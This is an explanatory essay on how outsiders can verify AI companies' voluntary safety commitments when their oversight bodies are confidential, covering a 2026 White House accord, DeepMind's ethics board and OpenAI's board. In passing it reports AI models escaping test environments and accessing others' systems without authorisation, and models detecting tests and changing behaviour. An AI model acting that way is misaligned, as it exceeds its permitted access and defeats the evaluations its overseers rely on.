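# Verifying voluntary AI safety commitments when the governance bodies are confidential

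## What have AI companies promised, and what is kept from outsiders?

Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Since 2023 they have made public promises about how they will decide. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required a company to make, though making it may create legal liability. Many of these promises depend on a governance body, which is a committee, board, trust or panel that, by the company's account, reviews, advises on or decides safety questions. Some companies name the body's members and describe its powers, while others disclose little more than its title. Verification means finding out, from evidence the company does not fully control, whether the company kept its promise and whether the body made any difference.

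The newest large promise is a short accord that President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the company signatories as the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also recently disclosed testing incidents.

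### The accord and its dates

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the wording:

1. Internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend). The areas listed are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
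2. An internal team, which the company must "empower", to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the whole, receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed.

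(Anyone comparing press reports should know that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, prints the hacking clause with "intended" where the other reports have "unintended". The second reading is the only one that makes sense.)

The September text had no dates. Those came on 3 December, at a meeting between the companies and the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump had announced the task force on 4 October under the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The White House published the dates on X on the evening of the meeting, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as five commitments. The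 last two columns below show each commitment's layer and whether a company could keep the commitment without telling the public anything.

| Deadline | Commitment | Layer | Could a company keep it in silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 2 | Yes |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | 3 | Yes |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 1 | No |
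| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 1 | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | 4 | Yes |

Only the roadmap has to be public. A company can form a team, hire an auditor and adopt standards without naming any of them. The commitment to a January board meeting is weaker still, because the companies agreed only to "aim" for it, and a company whose committee never meets that month can say that it tried. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have no settled standards to apply. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

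These commitments carry no penalties. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, says this of the December dates, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the September announcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Asked about outside checks, he told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody come in and get into these models because they are so complex. For cases of misuse, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers and is therefore the likeliest federal body to act if one of these promises turned out to be false.

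It is not entirely clear which board the fourth layer refers to. Musk signed for xAI in September, but the December list has SpaceX, which merged with xAI earlier in 2026. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and the independent directors sit on Alphabet's board. The fourth layer presumably refers to the parent's board in both cases, but an outsider checking in February whether "the committee" met will first have to establish which company's committee that is.

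The accord also goes by two names. Free Press Journal and Duball give the title of the signed document as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and Mascellino all call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Both names refer to the same document, since the date, the signatories and the four layers match. Basu gives its length as one page and Mascellino as two, but the page of signatures accounts for the difference. "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is more likely to be the formal title, because Free Press Journal applies it to the signed text itself. The other seems to be the name under which Trump released the document, though the document may well carry both. "Super Intelligence" here means artificial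 intelligence in general, not machines cleverer than people. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an executive order, signed the same day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use.

The signatories did not agree on how much they had done. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as more or less finished, and wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Among outsiders, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord for the libertarian Cato Institute as a path towards a self-regulation standard, but with questions still open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation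 and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Their disagreement is about whether self-regulation is enough, which is a separate question from whether it is happening.

### Earlier promises

The accord's direct predecessor is a set of commitments that the Biden White House secured in July 2023 from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies mostly promised to take actions themselves, such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Some commitments also provided for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that there was no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris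 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them and describes the promises as a bridge to government action. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came near them, up to and including not building or releasing the model. The companies also promised to set up internal accountability and governance arrangements. They agreed to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.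 They were to share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. These exceptions are reasonable in principle, but each company decides for itself when they apply.

The United Kingdom's Dumfries House Principles, of December 2026, are the latest addition to the series.

The first White House promises were about conduct, such as testing a model before release, and an outsider could at least ask to see the test. In three of the newest accord's four layers, companies instead promise oversight by a team, an auditor or a committee. Checking whether a company has kept such a promise requires information about the overseeing body, which the company can withhold in several ways.

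### Six layers of secrecy

A company can publish or hide at least six separate facts about a governance body, so whether the committee is secret is too coarse a question. These layers of secrecy are unrelated to the accord's four layers of control.

- Existence, or whether there is a body at all. A signatory could set up its monitoring team on 31 December and never mention it in public.
- Mandate, the questions the body is there to consider. A "safety committee" might review every model, or only those that could help someone make a weapon, and its name would be the same.
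- Powers, what it can make the company do. OpenAI has stated that one of its bodies can delay a release and that another only recommends.
- Members. Google never named the people on the ethics board it promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014.
- Proceedings: how often the body meets, what evidence it sees, who disagrees. The accord's January board meeting could take ten minutes or two days.
- Decisions, meaning what the body concluded and whether the company complied. A company can announce that its committee "reviewed" a model without disclosing the verdict.

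A body can disclose some of these facts and withhold others. A criminal jury's mandate, powers and verdict are public, but it deliberates in private. Anonymous peer review at a journal hides the reviewers' names but shows authors the decision. So withholding one of these facts is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Publishing one may also reveal little, since a body with a public list of eminent members may still have no power to stop anything.

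### What the companies publish about their own bodies

The table applies the six layers to the main safety bodies at six companies, using the companies' own documents from 2023 to 2025. For OpenAI, these are its September 2024 update on safety practices and its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it assesses dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published an account of its trust in 2023, and Microsoft described its board in safety policies issued that year. Google DeepMind describes its councils on its responsibility pages and in its Frontier Safety Framework. The sources for Meta and xAI are the Frontier AI Framework and the Risk Management Framework, respectively, both from 2025. Companies revise such documents often, so the table is a baseline for the January 2027 deadline and may not show who sits on these bodies today. "Not found" means that these documents do not give the fact,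 which does not prove that the company is keeping it secret. The company may have published it elsewhere.

| Company | Body | Existence | Mandate | Powers | Members | Proceedings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee (board) | Public | Public | Public | Public | Not found | Partly |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (staff) | Public | Public | Public | Not found | Not found | Partly |
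| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Public | Public | Partly | Public | Not found | Partly |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Public | Public | Partly | Co-chairs only | Not found | Not found |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Public | Public | Partly | Leader only | Not found | Not found |
| Microsoft | Deployment Safety Board (joint with OpenAI) | Public | Public | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found |
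| Meta | No standing body found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| xAI/SpaceX | No standing body found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Meta's framework leaves release decisions to senior leaders, and xAI's assigns particular risks to "risk owners" inside the company. Both frameworks identify decision-makers, but neither names a committee about which one could ask the six questions. Microsoft did not sign the 2026 accord, so the new deadlines don't apply to it.

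Companies that have a safety body readily disclose its existence and mandate, which are easy to share and reflect well on them. For powers, "partly" usually means that a company explains what the body reviews but doesn't make clear what happens if the body objects. The proceedings column is empty because none of the six companies regularly showed outsiders what its safety body had read or argued about. Outsiders would need that information to tell whether a committee does real work or exists for show.

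OpenAI has the fullest rows, but its recent history is a reason not to read too much into them. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's retelling, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. The accounts by Basu and Duball don't establish what the board's safety committee knew, so they don't show that it failed. But the public learned of the warnings from emails that reached a newspaper. Outsiders could not have learned that staff were raising an alarm from what OpenAI had published about the committee, which covered its mandate, powers and membership.

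The accord may incidentally improve the table in one place. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, so they name their directors and standing board committees in annual statements to shareholders. If they give the fourth layer to a standing committee, they will probably name its members in those statements, whatever they decide to disclose about safety. There is no comparable routine disclosure for the internal team or the auditor's report.

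### A testing framework nobody outside can read

The US government also withheld information in the summer of 2026. At the start of June, the White House issued an executive order titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It directs the National Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks of how well frontier models can carry out advanced cyber operations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. By then the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing the models, but it declined to publish the framework, and smaller AI companies were unhappy.

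Outsiders face two kinds of secrecy. One is classification, which applies to the benchmarks, and the case for it is fairly strong. A detailed test of offensive hacking is partly a guide to it, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or badly if that suits the developer. An authorized official must make the decision to classify, on grounds of national security.

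The framework as a whole is merely withheld, though it may draw on classified material. A testing framework also sets procedures, such as which models a company should submit, how long before release, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad one. Publishing these procedures seems unlikely to help an attacker. It would help smaller developers, who cannot prepare for a procedure they have not seen, while their larger competitors were present when it was discussed.

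If a company announces that it took part in the federal testing framework and then released its model, the statement may be true. But outsiders who can't see the framework can't tell whether taking part meant weeks of hostile testing or an afternoon's briefing, or whether the company was free to ignore the result. They know the promise and the testing body, but not the standard. Google DeepMind has published its standard, in its own framework, but most members of the councils that apply it are not publicly named. A promise can also be secret, if a company gives an undertaking to officials under terms that neither side publishes.

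By 31 January 2027, each signatory of the accord must have minimum internal standards for its safety controls. Each will write its own, and the same gap will recur because the December commitments do not require any of them to publish the standards.

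## What happened to earlier AI oversight bodies, secret and public?

The councils Google DeepMind lists today had a predecessor that outsiders spent years trying to learn about. DeepMind is a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. When they sold it to Google in January 2014, they secured an ethics board as part of the deal. Enough people have since talked about that board that we can compare what outsiders heard with what was happening.

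### DeepMind's ethics board

Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI work. According to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, and they sold to Google. Turning down the larger payout is fairly good evidence that the founders cared about the board, but it is no evidence that Google did.

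Outsiders knew little of this in 2014. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) reports that Google confirmed the purchase but declined to comment further. The public learned of the ethics board from a leak. Within days, two professional ethicists, Lin and Selinger (2014), asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind enough to insist on one. They listed the guesses then circulating, from a robot army to a better search engine. Google had not yet convened the board, so nobody could assess whether it was working. The only thing to inspect was the contract, which was secret. Later that year Hassabis was still setting up the board, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*.

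The board met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room beside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind. According to ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a longer text of the New York Times investigation, the others who attended included Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt from Google, the investor Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival. The founders said they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. In a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", Suleyman warned that disinformation and lost jobs would turn the public against Google, and argued that the company would have to share its wealth. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page agreed.

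The reporters found that there was no second meeting. Musk's biographer had already described the "first and only meeting" of a "safety council" that Musk had come to regard as worthless, in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023). Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on Hassabis and DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, also describes the August 2015 meeting and its failure. Musk's opinion of the council is weak evidence on its own, because he had tried to stop the sale and went on to compete with Google. The newspaper, however, had three sources familiar with the meeting.

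Three of the people at the meeting ran the company that the board was supposed to oversee. Two others, Musk and Hoffman, helped back OpenAI, which started as a rival laboratory later that year. Google then had a defensible reason not to invite them back, since no company wants to share its research plans with a competitor's funders, but it could still have appointed other people. If the membership had been public, anyone who read the announcement of OpenAI could have noticed the conflict of interest and asked what would happen to the board.

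Outsiders heard a more reassuring account. In the spring of 2016, Hassabis described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and expected to release their names shortly. That December, Nature World News (2016) reported that Suleyman had still not named anyone, although he said he wanted to. In October 2017, DeepMind launched a public research group, DeepMind Ethics & Society. The launch announcement, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), said that technologists must take responsibility for the effects of their work. The group had six independent fellows and promised to publish all its research, but it had no apparent authority over DeepMind, and Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret* found no indication that it would examine DeepMind's own work. The older board, which did have authority, at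 least on paper, remained secret. Suleyman told Wired UK that it focused on the ethical questions AGI would raise.

These accounts don't quite fit together. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), which drew on The Guardian, dates the board's first meeting to early 2016, months after what was supposedly its only meeting. The philosophers and lawyers Hassabis mentioned also don't sound much like the people who met at SpaceX. The published accounts don't settle why these details conflict. The press may have had the date wrong, or there may have been two bodies: an external council that ended after one meeting and an internal board that continued in some form. If there were two, Suleyman's remark in 2017 was more candid than it now looks.

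### The negotiations with Google

By 2017 the founders were unhappy with the arrangement. They tried to break away from Google that year, according to the New York Times investigation, and Google responded by raising pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff.

The contract behind the board became public only in 2019, when Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. One source told Hodson that this was more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". A reader in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that the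 board was stronger than previously thought. Hodson's source may have been right about the contract, but a board with strong legal powers may still never meet to use them.

DeepMind's founders and Google talked for years about a more independent structure for DeepMind, as Mallaby's book also recounts. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the founders had sought, among other ideas, the kind of legal structure nonprofit groups use, and that Google had called off the talks. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

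Google has since integrated the laboratory further. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without becoming DeepMind's chief executive, and he reports directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputes that power is shifting to its headquarters and says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

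The condition about military use is also in doubt. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models, which Google DeepMind builds, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Either the founders gave up the condition at some point or Google reads it narrowly. But outsiders found out about the deal within weeks, and more than 580 employees signed a letter against it. By contrast, it took eight years for anyone to report publicly that the ethics board had met only once.

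### Could anyone have told at the time?

Between 2015 and 2019, outsiders received refusals to comment, promises to name the members soon, and general assurances. They would have heard the same things whether the board was working privately or had stopped meeting, so these responses were almost useless for telling which was true. Still, each broken promise to release the names should have slightly lowered an outsider's confidence that the board was working.

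Outsiders learned more when Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, which worked with British hospitals. In 2016 Suleyman had written that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. Google announced the move in November 2018, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice, according to documents that Hodson cites. DeepMind responded that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that moving the service to Google would not entitle Google to use the data for other products. The health work presumably fell outside the AGI agreement, so the episode could not show whether the ethics board was active, but it gave outsiders some idea of how much say DeepMind had when Google wanted something.

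DeepMind would have helped more by disclosing how many times the board had met, when it last met, how many members worked for neither Google nor DeepMind, and whether the board had ever asked for a change and, if so, whether the company made it. DeepMind could have disclosed all of this without exposing any research or naming a member. It could also have lied, but a former member can contradict a specific claim, such as that the board met four times last year, while a claim that ethics is a priority is too vague for anyone to contradict.

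DeepMind's ethics board may not have met because it had nothing to do yet. The agreement concerned AGI, whenever somebody might create it, and in 2016 DeepMind's most famous product was a program that played the board game Go. That is a decent defence, but the arrival of AGI is hard to recognise. Somebody has to decide when the board's job begins, and a board that never meets is badly placed to do it. The founders, who knew the agreement better than any outsider, also spent years asking Google for something stronger.

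### Bodies that the public could see

The obvious conclusion is that publicity would have fixed all this. Google and OpenAI have, between them, supplied three tests of that idea.

DeepMind's health division had its own review panel of nine publicly named experts, set up in February 2016. Its chair, Julian Huppert, argued that it provided "more radical governance" because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. Another member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the accountability and powers of a non-executive director, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. The two members' views are compatible, since a panel can be free to speak without having the power to make the company act. Google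 absorbed the health division, and by April 2019 it was disbanding the panel, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

That same month Google also lost a much more prominent body, its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it cancelled little more than a week after announcing it. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* explains that Google created the council of eight outsiders partly to avoid another backlash like the one over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. One member, Alessandro Acquisti, left after four days, according to Android Authority's *Google's week-old AI ethics group is already a hot mess*. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and the foundation's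 scepticism about climate change. The inclusion of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also controversial, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* summarises. Four meetings had been planned for 2019, according to Piper (2019) in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, but the council held none of them.

Publicity mattered because employees could object to the council's members only if they knew who they were. But Google could close the council whenever it wanted, and it did so instead of changing the membership or defending it. A secret council with the same eight members would probably have lasted past that spring. It is impossible to say whether it would have influenced anything, because the public council closed before giving any advice.

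OpenAI's board is a harder test because it had legal power and used it. In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive. Their names and powers were public, as was their duty to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' returns. On 17 November four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors pressed for his return, and most of the staff threatened to resign. Within five days the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

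OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. The company needed its staff and its investors' money, and it could lose both. Disclosing the board's membership or formal powers beforehand would not have changed that.

The OpenAI board was probably not public enough for the episode to be a clean test of full publicity. Outsiders knew who the directors were and what they could do, but the proceedings were private, and the directors gave no examples of what Altman had been less than candid about. Some employees might have sided with them if they had given examples. The episode is not a clean test of a safety decision either. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require removal, and that the decision had not come from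 concerns about product safety. OpenAI published a summary of the review but kept the full report private.

Even a board with well-known members can keep a serious dispute quiet. Five people told The New York Times that Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers had gone to the board years earlier to try to push Altman out, and had left to found Anthropic after that failed. Anthropic denies that its founders tried to remove Altman.

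These cases suggest that publicity helps outsiders detect an oversight body's failure sooner but does not give the body power it lacks. Secrecy deprived outsiders of the evidence that DeepMind's board was dormant, while the public saw OpenAI's board lose its dispute with Sam Altman in under a week. If Google had published the DeepMind board's members and meeting dates, embarrassment might well have led it to hold a second meeting and find some new members. It is less clear that a second meeting would have constrained anyone, since Google's leaders sat on the board and dismissed the warnings they heard at the first.

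### How far can four cases be trusted?

A defender of safety boards could reply that these cases are famous because they went wrong. When a committee persuades a company to delay a model, or to drop a product before the public has heard of it, journalists do not write about it, and the company may have good commercial reasons not to mention it. The sample is also narrow, since three of the four bodies belonged to Google or its subsidiary. The cases may therefore reflect that corporate group more than oversight bodies in general.

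Nobody can work out from four cases like these what share of safety boards fail, but a single well-documented case is enough to show what is possible. A company can let a board lapse while its executives still speak of it as active, and directors with undisputed legal authority can lose to the people they are supposed to govern. Anyone who relies on a board's existence or formal powers has to allow for both possibilities.

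The public record leaves out boards that quietly stop meeting as well as those that quietly succeed. DeepMind's lapsed board came to light partly because it involved Elon Musk, who fell out with Google, started a competitor and talked to a biographer. A committee of little-known lawyers and engineers could lapse in the same way without anyone outside hearing of it. The boards unknown to outsiders therefore include some that work well and some that do nothing, and we can't estimate the proportions from the famous failures.

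## How does real governance differ from symbolic governance?

A safety board that works and one that does nothing can look alike from outside. Sociologists have studied this problem in schools, employers and listed companies since the 1970s. Symbolic governance is formally adopted but does not change what the organisation does. DeepMind's ethics board, which met only once, was an obvious example. Most symbolic bodies are harder to recognise because they meet regularly and their members may be sincere.

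### Two kinds of gap

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt offices, programmes and written procedures partly because society regards some of them as marks of a properly run organisation. Adopting these brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they help with the work. This added to the standard explanation that formal structures coordinate the work, since researchers kept finding that people ignored them. In one of the paper's examples, safety becomes a public issue with its own professionals, and organisations then adopt safety programmes and hire those professionals.

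Following every adopted rule would often disrupt an organisation's work, but dropping the rules would lose it support. Many organisations therefore keep the rules on paper but don't follow them in daily work. Sociologists call a lasting gap between rules and practice decoupling. Managers maintain this gap, without anyone having to lie, by inspecting less and relying on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

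Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law in 1992. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant. They could create anti-discrimination offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which were visible signs of effort but left managers much of their old freedom over hiring and promotion. The White House accord leaves AI companies similar room to decide what its terms mean. An "independent" committee member could be someone who has never had a financial tie to the company, or merely someone who doesn't work there now.

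Besides a gap between policy and practice, an organisation can have a gap between practice and outcome, where it does what it promised but the promised activity does little for the goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this second gap had become more common and mattered more. They expected organisations with this gap to grow more complex internally, perpetually reform themselves and divert resources from their main purpose. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both gaps in a random sample of 200 charities around San Francisco. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some had never put the plan into effect, and others followed it routinely although it had little to do with the charity's purpose.

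An AI company would have a gap between policy and practice if its policy required a committee to review every model and the committee skipped some. It would have a gap between practice and outcome if the committee reviewed every model using tests that miss the danger. The second gap is plausible because, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A company could therefore test faithfully and still learn little about how its model will behave after release.

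### Promises that companies made to shareholders

The best measurements of decoupling come from corporate finance, where researchers could check whether companies had done what they announced. In the 1980s, large American shareholders wanted chief executives' pay to depend on results. Many companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which reward executives for meeting profit targets over three to six years. Executives get nothing unless the company makes a grant under the plan, so a company could announce a plan and never use it.

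Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives but made little or no use of them. This was more common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use the plans, while later ones seemed to adopt them for respectability. If AI companies follow the same pattern, a safety body created to meet the accord's January deadline deserves more suspicion than one set up before anyone asked for it. DeepMind's board is a reason not to rely too heavily on timing, since it was set up very early.

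In a later study, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), Westphal and Zajac measured what companies gained. They found 197 new plans among 408 companies between 1985 and 1991, and the companies made no grants under 102 of those plans. They then calculated each company's excess return, the amount by which its shares outperformed comparable shares, over the two days around the announcement.

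| Type of plan | Number of plans | Average excess return over two days |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 95 | 1.85% |
| Never used | 102 | 2.13% |
| Never used, but presented as aligning executives with shareholders | 53 | 2.83% |
| Never used, and presented without that explanation | 49 | 1.37% |

The market rewarded unused plans about as well as real ones, and it rewarded the right explanation more than it rewarded use. Returns were still positive when the researchers extended the window to more than a year. Companies with many professional investors got the same benefit, so small shareholders were not the only ones impressed. (Westphal and Zajac acknowledge an earlier study, by Gaver and colleagues, that found no significant market reaction to such plans.)

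Unused plans also seem to have held back other reforms. Investors at the time wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and chair of the board. By the study's estimates, companies that had recently adopted a plan but never used it had less than half the odds of splitting the two jobs, compared with companies that had adopted no plan. This is a correlation, but it held after controlling for company size, profitability and the board's existing power. A symbolic safety committee could do harm in the same way, by satisfying people who would otherwise press for a real one.

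Investors who read carefully could see when a plan had no grants, because companies normally announced a plan and its first grants in the same document. But they had no particular reason to know that an unused plan would stay unused. For an AI safety body, the equivalent public information would be a record of what it had reviewed and changed. None of the six companies compared published such a record regularly.

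Share buybacks produced a similar result. In a buyback programme, the board approves a plan for the company to buy a set number of its own shares, with no firm date, to return spare cash to shareholders. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large US companies, which adopted such plans in growing numbers from 1985 to 1991. In an average year with a plan open, a company bought only 9 per cent of the shares it was still authorised to buy.

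Companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board. The measure of power combined how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also bought less if their directors sat on other boards that had left such plans unused, apparently because directors learned from one another that this was possible.

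Investors did not seem to learn. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) summarises a later study by the same two researchers, covering 860 buyback plans at 463 companies between 1980 and 1994. Investors responded more positively to announcements over time, even as companies carried out less of what they announced.

The finance professor David Ikenberry said in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009) that phantom buyback programmes exist but are rare, and that most programmes have sound economic motives. Baker, Veit and Powell, in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, note that it is illegal for a company to deliberately announce a larger buyback than it expects to make. These views are compatible with the low completion rates, which are good evidence of a gap between policy and practice but much weaker evidence of bad faith. Ikenberry was talking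 about companies that never meant to buy, whereas Westphal and Zajac counted shares that companies did not buy, for whatever reason. A company may sincerely plan a buyback and then need the cash for a lawsuit or a price war.

### Six properties of a working body

The finance researchers could count grants and shares, but a safety committee has no such obvious output, so an outsider has to work out what a functioning one would need. Suppose a company is about to release a model that its safety body would oppose if it had the facts. The body can change the outcome only if someone brings it the case, it gets the facts, and its members have time to understand them. At least one member must also be willing to object, the objection must be able to stop the release, and the company must face consequences for ignoring it. The table lists these conditions as six properties, with the evidence each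 would leave outside the company and the layer of secrecy most likely to hide that evidence.

| Property | Trace outside the company | Layer that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that bring cases to the body automatically | A list of events that require a review, which outsiders can compare with the company's releases | Mandate |
| Information that does not come only from those it oversees | An outside tester who reports to the body, or a channel for staff to reach it | Proceedings |
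| Staff and time | Job advertisements, a budget, the number and length of meetings | Proceedings |
| Members who can afford to dissent | Terms of appointment and removal, other ties to the company, public resignations | Members |
| Authority to stop something | A charter or contract that grants the power, a delayed or altered release | Powers |
| Consequences when the company ignores it | Published reasons for overruling the body, a penalty, a protest by members | Decisions |

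If a company hides the body's existence, it hides all six traces.

The case of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, shows why it matters what triggers a board meeting. The company had an AI ethics board of eleven outsiders for three years. In June 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven resigned. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond properly to an emergency. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), which discusses the Axon case, suggests that a board could hold special meetings on listed occasions, such as before the release of a new model.

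Part-time directors rely on management for most of what they know about the company. Schuett and colleagues propose that an ethics board could commission its own audit, send members to research teams' meetings, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. Employees on an internal committee usually hear things sooner than outsiders, but often from the people whose work they review.

A company can easily promise that its board will spend time on the work, and the promise is fairly easy to check. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, with other contact in between, and the company paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. That might be enough for commenting on a policy, but it would not be enough for examining the evidence behind several model releases.

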